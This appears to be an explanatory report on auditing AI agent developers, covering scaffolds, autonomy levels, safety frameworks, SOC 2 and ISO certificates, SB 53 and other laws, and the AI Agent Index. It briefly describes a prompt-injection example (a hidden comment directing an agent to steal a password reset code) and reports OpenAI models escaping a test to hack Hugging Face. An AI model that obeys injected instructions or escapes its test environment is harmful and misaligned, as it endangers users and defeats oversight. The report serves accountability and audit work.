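# Auditing AI agent developers: technical practices, safety reporting and risk management

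## What AI agents are, who builds them and what an audit of a developer is

An AI agent is a software system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human involvement. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent can open a website, fill in a form, edit a file or send a message, then use the result to choose its next step. An agent developer is a company that builds and offers such a system, whether or not it made the underlying AI model. An audit of an agent developer independently checks the company's claims and practices against stated criteria and produces a finding backed by evidence.

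Most of what outsiders know about the safety of agents comes from the companies that sell them. An auditor would need to look beyond those companies' statements, and what they examine would depend on how an agent works and who controls its parts.

### From a request to an action

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and images and produces text. The model cannot click a button without a scaffold, the software around it that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Many engineers call this software a "harness", and Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) use that word for the whole layer in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. Some writers use "scaffold" for what developers assemble beforehand and "harness" for the software that runs it, but the distinction is hard to maintain because the running software keeps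 rebuilding the scaffold's contents.

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who wants to submit receipts from a business trip through an employer's expense system. Suppose that system is an online form. The scaffold sends the model the request, the standing instructions and a list of the tools it may use. The model produces a plan to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and the vendor, pick a category and fill in the form. It then writes its first action in a fixed format, which the scaffold turns into a real click or keystroke. The scaffold sends the changed page back to the model, and the loop starts again.

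OpenAI's ChatGPT agent filled in forms using screenshots of a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent paused at a login and the user took over the browser. The agent captured no screenshots while the user was in control, which helped prevent it from accessing the password.

Suppose the form rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. In Anthropic's example, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy on a shared drive. It stops partly because Anthropic's training rewards models for pausing in ambiguous situations, and partly because of the user's settings. Users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". An instruction such as "never submit expenses without confirmation" is weaker than these settings. Gertler and colleagues point out that such guidance is only more text for the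 model to read, and that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. Finding the instruction therefore doesn't show an auditor that such a control exists.

Permissions differ from sandboxing, which sets technical limits on what the agent can reach. An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still delete the user's files there without asking, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has escaped the sandbox. If a company reports only a single "security layer", readers cannot tell which of these two failures they face.

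Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that is looking for a restaurant and finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to a hostile website.

The same model can solve many more tasks with one scaffold than with another. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks with a scaffold made for that test and 6.7% with a general-purpose one. Gertler and colleagues also cite a sixfold gap between two coding scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.5, 2% against 12%, but the test had only 50 tasks, so the difference is one solved task against six. A controlled comparison on 169 tasks gives stronger evidence. With the model held fixed, one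 package of scaffold changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

Safety results also depend on the scaffold and instructions. OpenAI has reported that its models' measured tendency to attack computers outside the scope of a test can be more than a hundred times lower under the scaffold and instructions of its commercial products than in its research set-up. That is the company's own figure from a single evaluation, and Gertler and colleagues warn against reading it as a general multiplier. Even so, it makes tests of a bare model doubtful evidence about an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict what an agent will do, because a model inside a scaffold receives different inputs, produces different outputs and interacts with its surroundings.

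### Three kinds of agent, and who controls them

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts 30 widely used products into three kinds. Chat agents are chat applications with extensive access to tools. They include Claude Code, which works in a programmer's terminal. Browser agents mainly operate web pages, or a whole computer or phone. Enterprise agents run inside business software, where customers often assemble them from ready-made pieces to handle sales, support or personnel work.

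The three products that Staufer and colleagues chose as case studies divide control differently. Comet is a browser made by Perplexity, an AI search company. Breeze is a line of agents from HubSpot, which sells software for managing customers. The table is current as of 31 December 2025.

| | ChatGPT Agent (chat) | Comet (browser) | Breeze (enterprise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's own | Largely other companies' models | OpenAI's models, which HubSpot's platform selects automatically |
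| Scaffold | OpenAI | Perplexity | HubSpot provides templates; customers design the agent within them |
| Approval of actions | The user approves sensitive steps such as a checkout | The agent proceeds on its own once a task starts | The customer decides; approval is on by default, but background workflows can run without it |
| Where it runs | A virtual computer that OpenAI hosts | The user's browser, which is Comet itself | HubSpot's platform, mostly on the customer's own data |

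OpenAI could in principle trace a failure in the expense form through every layer it built, from the model's training to the confirmation prompt. Perplexity can change the scaffold but must accept most of the model's behaviour. HubSpot and its customers both shape the finished Breeze agent, but HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and customers cannot inspect the model. None of the three companies has much control over the outside websites and tools its agents interact with.

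AI agents and their controls can change within months, so a finding about an agent needs to include the version and date. OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) in July 2025, but by September 2026 it had withdrawn the product and was sending users to a successor, ChatGPT Work. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies*, reported the successor's launch on 9 July 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI's browser agent, Atlas, lasted about ten months, as Hale (2026) reported the same month in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. The controls also changed. ChatGPT agent had handed the browser to the user at a login, but the browser in ChatGPT Work at first stopped the task, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

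### Levels of autonomy

How much an agent does alone is partly a matter of choice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same model, the same tools and the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI:

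1. The user is an operator. The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on demand.
2. The user is a collaborator. Both draft the plan and divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work but seeks the user's views along the way. The user can comment or pause the work, though not necessarily take over.
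4. The user is an approver. The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle, needs a password or wants a consequential step signed off.
5. The user is an observer. The agent makes every decision, and the user can read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

A very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, and a simple agent can have a high one. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the range of things an agent can do. A program that runs calculations all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy but little agency.

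Many products span several levels. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and Comet at 4 to 5. They place Breeze at 1 to 3 while a customer is designing an agent, and at 5 once the agent runs on automatic triggers. Other scales use the same words for different things. Feng and colleagues call the user a "consultant" at level 3, but a scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, uses that word for the AI at level 2.

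Level 4 is hard to audit because the safeguard is a person who approves or rejects what the agent proposes. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will approve whatever appears. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and it added a mode in Claude Code that lets them approve a whole plan at once. An auditor can easily confirm that an approval prompt exists, but needs records of what users did when they saw it to determine whether it stops anything.

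### What makes something an audit

An audit consists of a claim, a criterion, evidence and a finding. For example, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT agent's safeguards included user confirmations for high-impact actions. The criterion is the rule, promise or standard against which the auditor measures the practice. To use OpenAI's promise as the criterion, the auditor would first have to decide which actions count as high-impact and whether a single missed confirmation breaks the promise. The evidence might be the permission code, records of real tasks and attempts to make the agent skip the confirmation. Only OpenAI could have supplied some of this evidence. The logs it offered to business customers covered conversations with the agent but not individual actions, such as its use of the virtual computer. The finding would state whether the claim held, for which version, and with how much assurance,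 which is the degree of confidence the evidence justifies.

An audit usually starts with the developer's own documents. A system card, published with a model or agent, describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them; the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as one. A risk report gives the developer's argument for how much risk its systems pose and why. Companies may redact, or remove, sensitive information from such reports before publication. Documents about products on sale can also omit internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own models and agents, often before release. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, can see more.

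Several other activities resemble an audit and often feed into one. An evaluation tests what a model or agent can do or tends to do, but even an excellent evaluation may not show whether the company kept its promises. In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A failed attack doesn't prove that the system is secure, because the team may simply have run out of time, though a successful one does prove that a weakness exists. An incident investigation looks for the causes of something that went wrong, so it may not examine safeguards that were not involved.

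A certificate states that a product met a set of requirements, and may or may not be based on an audit. Feng and colleagues propose certifying an agent's level of autonomy. The developer would submit the agent and a written case that it stays at or below a given level, and an outside body would test that claim before issuing the certificate. A new tool or operating environment could invalidate the certificate. An index records the same facts about many products so that readers can compare them. The AI Agent Index did this using public information and correspondence with developers, without running any tests.

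*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for audits of AI companies. It defines such auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with evaluation of the companies' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both rely on deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including internal deployment, information security and how the company makes safety decisions.

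This definition is hard to apply to agent developers. Brundage and colleagues cover companies that train frontier models or significantly extend them, for instance by adding tool use, and exclude companies that merely deploy or integrate other firms' systems. OpenAI clearly qualifies, but Perplexity and HubSpot are harder to place. They argue for auditing model makers because the maker of a model shapes every product built on it, and because an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. An auditor at HubSpot could check the templates, the default permissions and the customer's controls but, unless someone had audited OpenAI's model, would have to take it on trust. Conversely, a HubSpot customer would learn little from a clean audit of OpenAI about a background workflow that runs without anyone's approval.

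### Where the demand comes from

Some of the demand for audits is commercial. Brundage and colleagues expect buyers to want a shared assessment so that each doesn't have to investigate separately, and insurers to want standardised data on a risk that some now exclude from their policies. They also see a conflict of interest inside developers, where pressure to release on time can lead a company to narrow its safety team's work or rush the team's approval. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and could gain business from such audits, so its forecasts of demand deserve some caution.

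Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection, and that companies tested their own systems by their own methods, without independent verification. Staufer and colleagues, who relied on public documents, warn that their Index may miss evaluations and risk management practices that companies keep internal. They suggest that future work include a more critical audit of the leading agent developers, comparing their technical practices, reporting and risk management.

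## The standards a developer can be measured against

An auditor can measure a developer against its own promises, technical and management standards, or the law. Developers can usually change their promises. Outside bodies write the standards, and adopting them is mostly voluntary. The American AI safety laws of 2025 and 2026 mainly require developers to publish their own rules and then follow them. The result of an audit against any of the three can therefore depend on how a developer worded a promise.

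### Promises in safety frameworks

Developers make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such frameworks, and four more have joined since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that AI companies had published by December 2025.

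| Element | Frameworks that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
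| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The standard for including an element is low. METR describes the oversight element as "intentions to implement" oversight mechanisms, so a company can include that element without yet having an overseer.

The thresholds leave even more to the developer's judgment. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. An auditor could check whether OpenAI tested real novices and used the 2021 baseline, but OpenAI decides how much help is meaningful. Anthropic's comparable threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift", but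 neither specifies an amount.

The promised responses are also open to interpretation. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards". xAI outlines quantitative thresholds and metrics in its framework, but says only that it "may utilize" them. Microsoft argues that thresholds should be qualitative because the science of assessing these risks is young and flexibility matters. This is reasonable, since a fixed test score can lose its meaning as models improve, but it leaves the company to judge whether it has crossed its own threshold.

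Promises about procedure are easier to check than promises that depend on a word like "meaningful". Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's account of how each severe harm could come about. An auditor can ask for the dated approvals.

Frameworks also miss much of what can go wrong with an agent. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and some add a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. METR's list of the threats covered by each framework does not mention prompt injection, or an agent that deletes its user's files. An auditor has to look for promises about such failures in system cards, help pages and contracts, such as OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before high-impact actions.

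Unless a law or contract says otherwise, the company itself checks whether it has kept these promises, and a breach mainly damages its reputation. Companies also revise their frameworks, so the auditor needs the version in force on the day of the decision under review.

### What the certificates cover

Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. Both involve an outside check, but that check does not cover an agent's behaviour.

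A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its system and the controls it has chosen to meet the criteria. A Type I report assesses the design of those controls on one date. A Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. If a control failed, the accountant lists the exception and may qualify the opinion.

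ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires a company to identify its security risks, choose controls, assign responsibility, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body checks this system, normally issues a three-year certificate, and checks the system again each year while the certificate is valid. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company doesn't fix serious failures.

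ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI. A certified company must have an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and keep reviewing both. The standard does not set a maximum rate at which an agent may follow malicious instructions or list actions that an agent must never take alone.

A company that sells an agent for filing expense claims could encrypt the receipts, restrict its engineers' access and review a register of AI risks every quarter. It could hold all three documents and still have an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a hotel receipt. The assessors would have made no mistake, because they examined how the company manages risk and data. The company also defines the scope of each assessment and may leave the agent out.

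These documents still help an auditor. A Type II report that covers the release process is some evidence that the company's change records are reliable, and an auditor needs those records to establish which version of the agent ran when.

Standards specifically for agents are more recent, and most are guidance. In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities, published a list of the ten main security risks of agentic applications, including hijacking of an agent's goal and misuse of its tools. In January 2026 Singapore's government issued a voluntary governance framework for agents, which covers limits on their powers and human accountability for what they do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards the following month. An auditor can use such guidance to decide what to look for, but a list of risks doesn't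 define how well a developer must address them to pass an audit.

AIUC-1 comes closer to a standard for a finished agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It combines a review of the developer's controls with repeated technical tests of the agent. The company has conflicting incentives, since certifying agents earns money but insuring them loses money when they fail. An auditor who relies on an AIUC-1 certificate should read the test results behind it and check that the tests covered the version in use.

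### Laws that make companies keep their own rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have combined annual revenue with their affiliates of more than $500 million. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds, outside assessment, incident response and internal use. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, which can be part of a system card. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

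New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has passed a third law on the same pattern, which adds an audit. The Illinois law passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

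The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show compliance in some other way.

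| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Begins January 2027 | Begins January 2027; framework and audit duties begin in 2028 | In force; the Commission gained power to fine model providers in August 2026 |
| Publication | Framework, and a report with each new model | Framework "in detail", and a report with each new model | As in California | Full framework and model report go to the Commission; public summaries where necessary |
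| Reports of serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside assessment | Developer describes its use of third parties | As in California | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluators test the riskiest models, with exceptions |
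| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For an auditor, the most useful part of SB 53 is the penalty clause that lets California's attorney general sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". New York's law has the same clause. Under both laws, a commitment that a company once published voluntarily can become legally binding.

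In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish for its latest models, including one for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. An outside group could make this allegation because anyone can check whether a document has been published. Outsiders would have had much less to check if OpenAI had promised only to run a test.

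Penalties for broken promises also give a company a reason to promise less or to promise vaguely. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two framework duties as identical, but the words "in detail" could give New York's regulator grounds to reject a vague framework. California has not yet settled how much detail it will expect. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists this among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

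California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 required annual third-party audits from 2030. New York's original bill required them too. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes their removal in New York to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

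Illinois kept the requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, under which a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, describes material deviations and assesses internal controls. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Trade groups objected that no certified auditors, methods or agreed safety standards yet existed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the industry has until 2028 to develop them, and that the audit is modest because the auditor compares a company with its own framework and does not judge whether the safeguards are adequate. This answers the objection about safety standards better than the one about methods because, as the Center itself points out, nobody can meaningfully audit a commitment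 that reads "we may also solicit external expert input".

The EU code goes further on content. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires a signatory to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The code also expects independent outside evaluators to test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. This testing does not assess whether the company followed its framework.

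### What the laws leave out

The state laws do not apply to a company merely because it builds agents. A frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model, and writing a scaffold around another company's model is not training. HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, so Breeze alone would not bring HubSpot under any of the three laws, however large its revenue. A company that fine-tunes another firm's frontier model is a harder case, because California's count of computing operations includes both the original training and later fine-tuning.

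European law goes a little further. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used for the original training. Few agent builders use close to that much. However, model providers must tell companies that build on their models what those models can and cannot do. Separate rules for AI systems in high-risk fields such as hiring and credit can cover an agent regardless of who trained its model. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

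Even for OpenAI or Anthropic, the state laws address only extreme harm, so an agent that sends one user's password code to a thief breaks none of their rules. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Harm from a model "in combination with other software" falls outside the definition if the model did not materially contribute, which could exclude harm caused by a failure in the scaffold.

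The duty to report incidents is nearly as narrow. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 didn't cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

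For most everyday agent failures, an auditor can only measure the developer against its own promises, the customer's contract and general law such as consumer and privacy protection.

### A warning from New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use software that scores or ranks job applicants only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

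For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The researchers could not establish whether those numbers reflect mass disobedience, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies and doesn't have to publish the decision. An employer without a published audit might have been breaking the law, but it might also have used no such tool, or have used one and concluded that a recruiter's judgement counted for more. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of a report doesn't reveal whether an employer complied.

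The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Local Law 144 also sets no minimum for the ratios it requires the auditor to calculate, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply with this law. An audit of an agent would have the same weakness if its only criterion were that the developer "tests for prompt injection".

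### From a promise to a criterion

The New York State Legislature's original AI bill, *A. 6453*, contained a good general rule for avoiding these problems, though it did not become law in that form. It would have required a developer's safety protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. It would also have required the developer to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

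Suppose the company that sells the expense agent promises, "We test before deployment." Almost any conduct would satisfy that promise, even an engineer trying the agent twice on the morning of its release. The auditor and the company could replace the promise with the following terms, in which the numbers are illustrative.

| Question | Term of the criterion |
|---|---|
| Which system? | The complete agent: model, scaffold, tools and default permissions |
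| Which version? | The exact build that customers receive, with a new test after any change to the model, the tools or the default permissions |
| Which test? | 300 attempts to make the agent file a false claim or send data to an outsider, using instructions hidden in receipts and web pages; the agent passes if none succeeds |
| By when? | Before any customer gains access, including customers in a pilot |
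| What evidence? | A test plan dated before the test, complete logs, the build's identifier, the release record and a signed decision |
| What is a breach? | Releasing a build that has not passed, or being unable to produce the evidence |

The criterion includes the first two terms because a model can behave differently in another scaffold and an agent can change without a visible release. HubSpot's platform, for example, automatically selects the model for a Breeze agent. If the criterion named only "Breeze", a test of last month's model would count for this month's, even if the platform had switched models.

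"Deployment" needs a definition too. In SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Under that definition, a company could give an untested agent to thousands of its own employees and still keep its promise. If the criterion is meant to cover internal deployment, its definition has to include making a model available to the company's own staff.

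When every attack in a test fails, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level, which is roughly 3/*n*. This limit is nearly 6% after fifty failed attempts and about 1% after three hundred. The calculation holds only for attacks like those tested, so a skilled attacker with a new method may succeed much more often.

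Suppose the company tests a build on 3 March and the agent passes. On 5 March an engineer gives the agent a tool for sending email, and on 6 March the company releases it. The company has kept its original promise to test before deployment, but it has breached the new criterion because customers received a build with a tool that the test never covered. The auditor can establish this from the build identifiers and the release record alone. If a customer's agent follows a hidden instruction in April, that alone would not breach this criterion, because the company promised only a certain test result, and an agent that achieved it could still fail later.

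The auditor should settle these terms with the company before looking at the evidence. Making a promise more specific afterwards would hold the company to something it never said. If the company refuses to be more specific, the auditor can report that the promise is too vague to check, which is useful to customers. A precise criterion can also be too easy to meet, so the auditor should say separately whether 300 attempts of this kind are a serious test.

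Some changes, such as a corrected spelling in a menu, don't justify a new test, and the company will want to decide which changes are exempt. The criterion can allow this if it also requires the company to record each exemption, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it. A release with neither a test nor a recorded exemption would then be a breach, which would deal with the problem that the researchers in New York City could not solve.

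## What public documents show about developers

Once auditors have settled the criteria, the easiest evidence to collect is what the developer has already published, because they don't need permission to read it. Several research groups have systematically reviewed these documents. The AI Agent Index covers agents themselves, while broader scorecards mostly grade companies and their models.

### How the AI Agent Index works

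Staufer and colleagues began by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for the most significant agents on the market, which produced 95 candidates. They compared the list with other catalogues, consulted two experts on Chinese products, and screened the candidates for agency, impact and practicality, leaving 30 products.

The agency criterion required a product to do most of a task on its own, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, be able to change things on a computer, and cope with vague requests of different kinds. The impact criterion required wide public interest (at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer with a recognised place in the industry, such as a signatory of the safety commitments made in Seoul. The practicality criterion required that the public be able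 to obtain the product, set it up without engineering skills, and use it for general tasks.

Under these criteria, the researchers left out GitHub Copilot because it only helps with code, but kept Claude Code because it can do general tasks by writing code. They also left out agents that companies use only internally, so the Index has no entries on internal deployment. The Index also omits most small developers, which Staufer and colleagues warn may be more or less open than large ones.

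The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 entries, covering details from price to emergency stops. Seven of them divided the work by field, so that the same person judged, for example, the sandboxing of every agent. This helps keep the entries comparable, since two people might disagree about what counts as a sandbox. But nobody had to read one developer's whole record, so they could more easily miss a contradiction between, for example, a help page and a system card.

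Annotators recorded only what applied to the agent, so they counted a safety test of the underlying model only if the developer had related it to the agent. They could open an account and look at the product's screens, but they ran no experiments.

They also distinguished "none found", meaning they had found no public information, from "none", meaning they had confirmed that the thing did not exist. An auditor needs the same distinction. If the entry for outside testing is "none found", the auditor can report finding no public information about outside testing, but not that no outsider has tested the agent.

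A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team discussed and settled 37 discrepancies, which affected fewer than 3% of entries. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 search the web for primary sources, and a person checked each of its suggestions. The low discrepancy rate doesn't measure independent agreement, because the second annotator was checking existing entries. GPT-5.2 was also given the existing entries, so both checks were better suited to catching misreadings than to finding documents the first annotator had missed.

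The companies were best placed to point out missing documents. On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent each one a draft of its entries and asked for corrections by 11 January, a period that included Christmas and New Year. Only 23% responded at all, and only four companies gave substantive comments. The researchers therefore published most of the entries without a real check by the developer, and a company's failure to reply doesn't mean that it agreed with its entries.

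### What the Index found

Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety fields for each of 30 agents and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. The fields were guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark performance, bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and known incidents. Enterprise agents had the highest share of empty entries (69 of 104, or 66%), followed by browser agents (24 of 40, or 60%) and chat agents (42 of 96, or 44%). Enterprise suppliers often share security documents with customers in confidence, which may explain part of their gap.

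Gaps were much rarer outside the safety category. The whole Index had 227 entries without information. If both counts treat gaps the same way, 92 of the 1,110 entries outside the safety category were empty, or about 8%. Most of these developers document their products, so a general lack of documentation can't explain the gaps on safety.

Information about the company or its general security was also easier to find than the results of testing the agent.

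| What the researchers found | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty or another way to report flaws | 18 |
| Reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Sandboxing or a virtual machine | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| System card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Third-party testing | 3 |

Only five agents had no documented compliance with standards such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, but 25 had no published internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents and count it as documented for three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They do not account for the other four. Some agents are hard to classify. HubSpot, for example, reports a penetration test of its Breeze agent but publishes neither the method nor the results.

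The number of agents with their own system cards is also uncertain. Staufer and colleagues name four: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But a case study in the same paper describes ChatGPT Agent as one of only two, alongside the Gemini product. The current AI Agent Index website gives the number as four, so that is the figure to use, but it depends on a broad reading of what counts as an agent's own card. The paper's full entry for Claude Code cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use does not appear under that name in the website's list of 30 agents. Auditors should check the four documents before relying on the number.

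A similar problem affects the finding on safety frameworks. Staufer and colleagues conclude that half of developers publish one because 15 of the 30 agents come from developers that do, but the 30 agents come from only 22 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have frameworks and together make ten of the agents. If those ten are among the 15, at most eight of the 22 developers have a framework, or 36%. An auditor of developers should count companies, although counting products is reasonable for someone choosing an agent.

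A filled safety field can record a problem. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and one of those entries records its use in a cyber-espionage campaign. Manus, a general-purpose agent, had information in only one field. It is also among the eight agents with known incidents or security concerns, so that field would be the one that records them.

For the 22 agents without a known incident, however, an empty entry may only mean that no incident has been publicly reported. If the annotators wrote "none found" for all of them, up to 22 of the 135 gaps are unrelated to secrecy. Removing the incident field altogether would leave 113 gaps in 210 entries, or 54%. This is close to the original 56%, so the main finding holds.

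### Why the two editions do not show a trend

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) described 67 systems as of the end of 2024, using 33 fields. It found a formal safety policy for 19.4% of the systems, published safety testing by the developer for 9.0%, and published external safety testing for 7.5%. A year later, the new edition found references to a safety framework for half of its agents. This comparison alone does not show that developers became much more responsible in 2025.

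The two groups of agents differ too much for that comparison. The 2024 edition included many academic and open-source projects, and most of its systems specialised in software engineering or computer use, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page. That edition also included a few systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as Google's Project Mariner. The 2025 edition excluded unreleased products and agents that only write code, and its impact criteria favoured large companies. The 2024 edition excluded IBM's watsonx because Casper and colleagues judged it no more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, but the 2025 edition includes watsonx Orchestrate.

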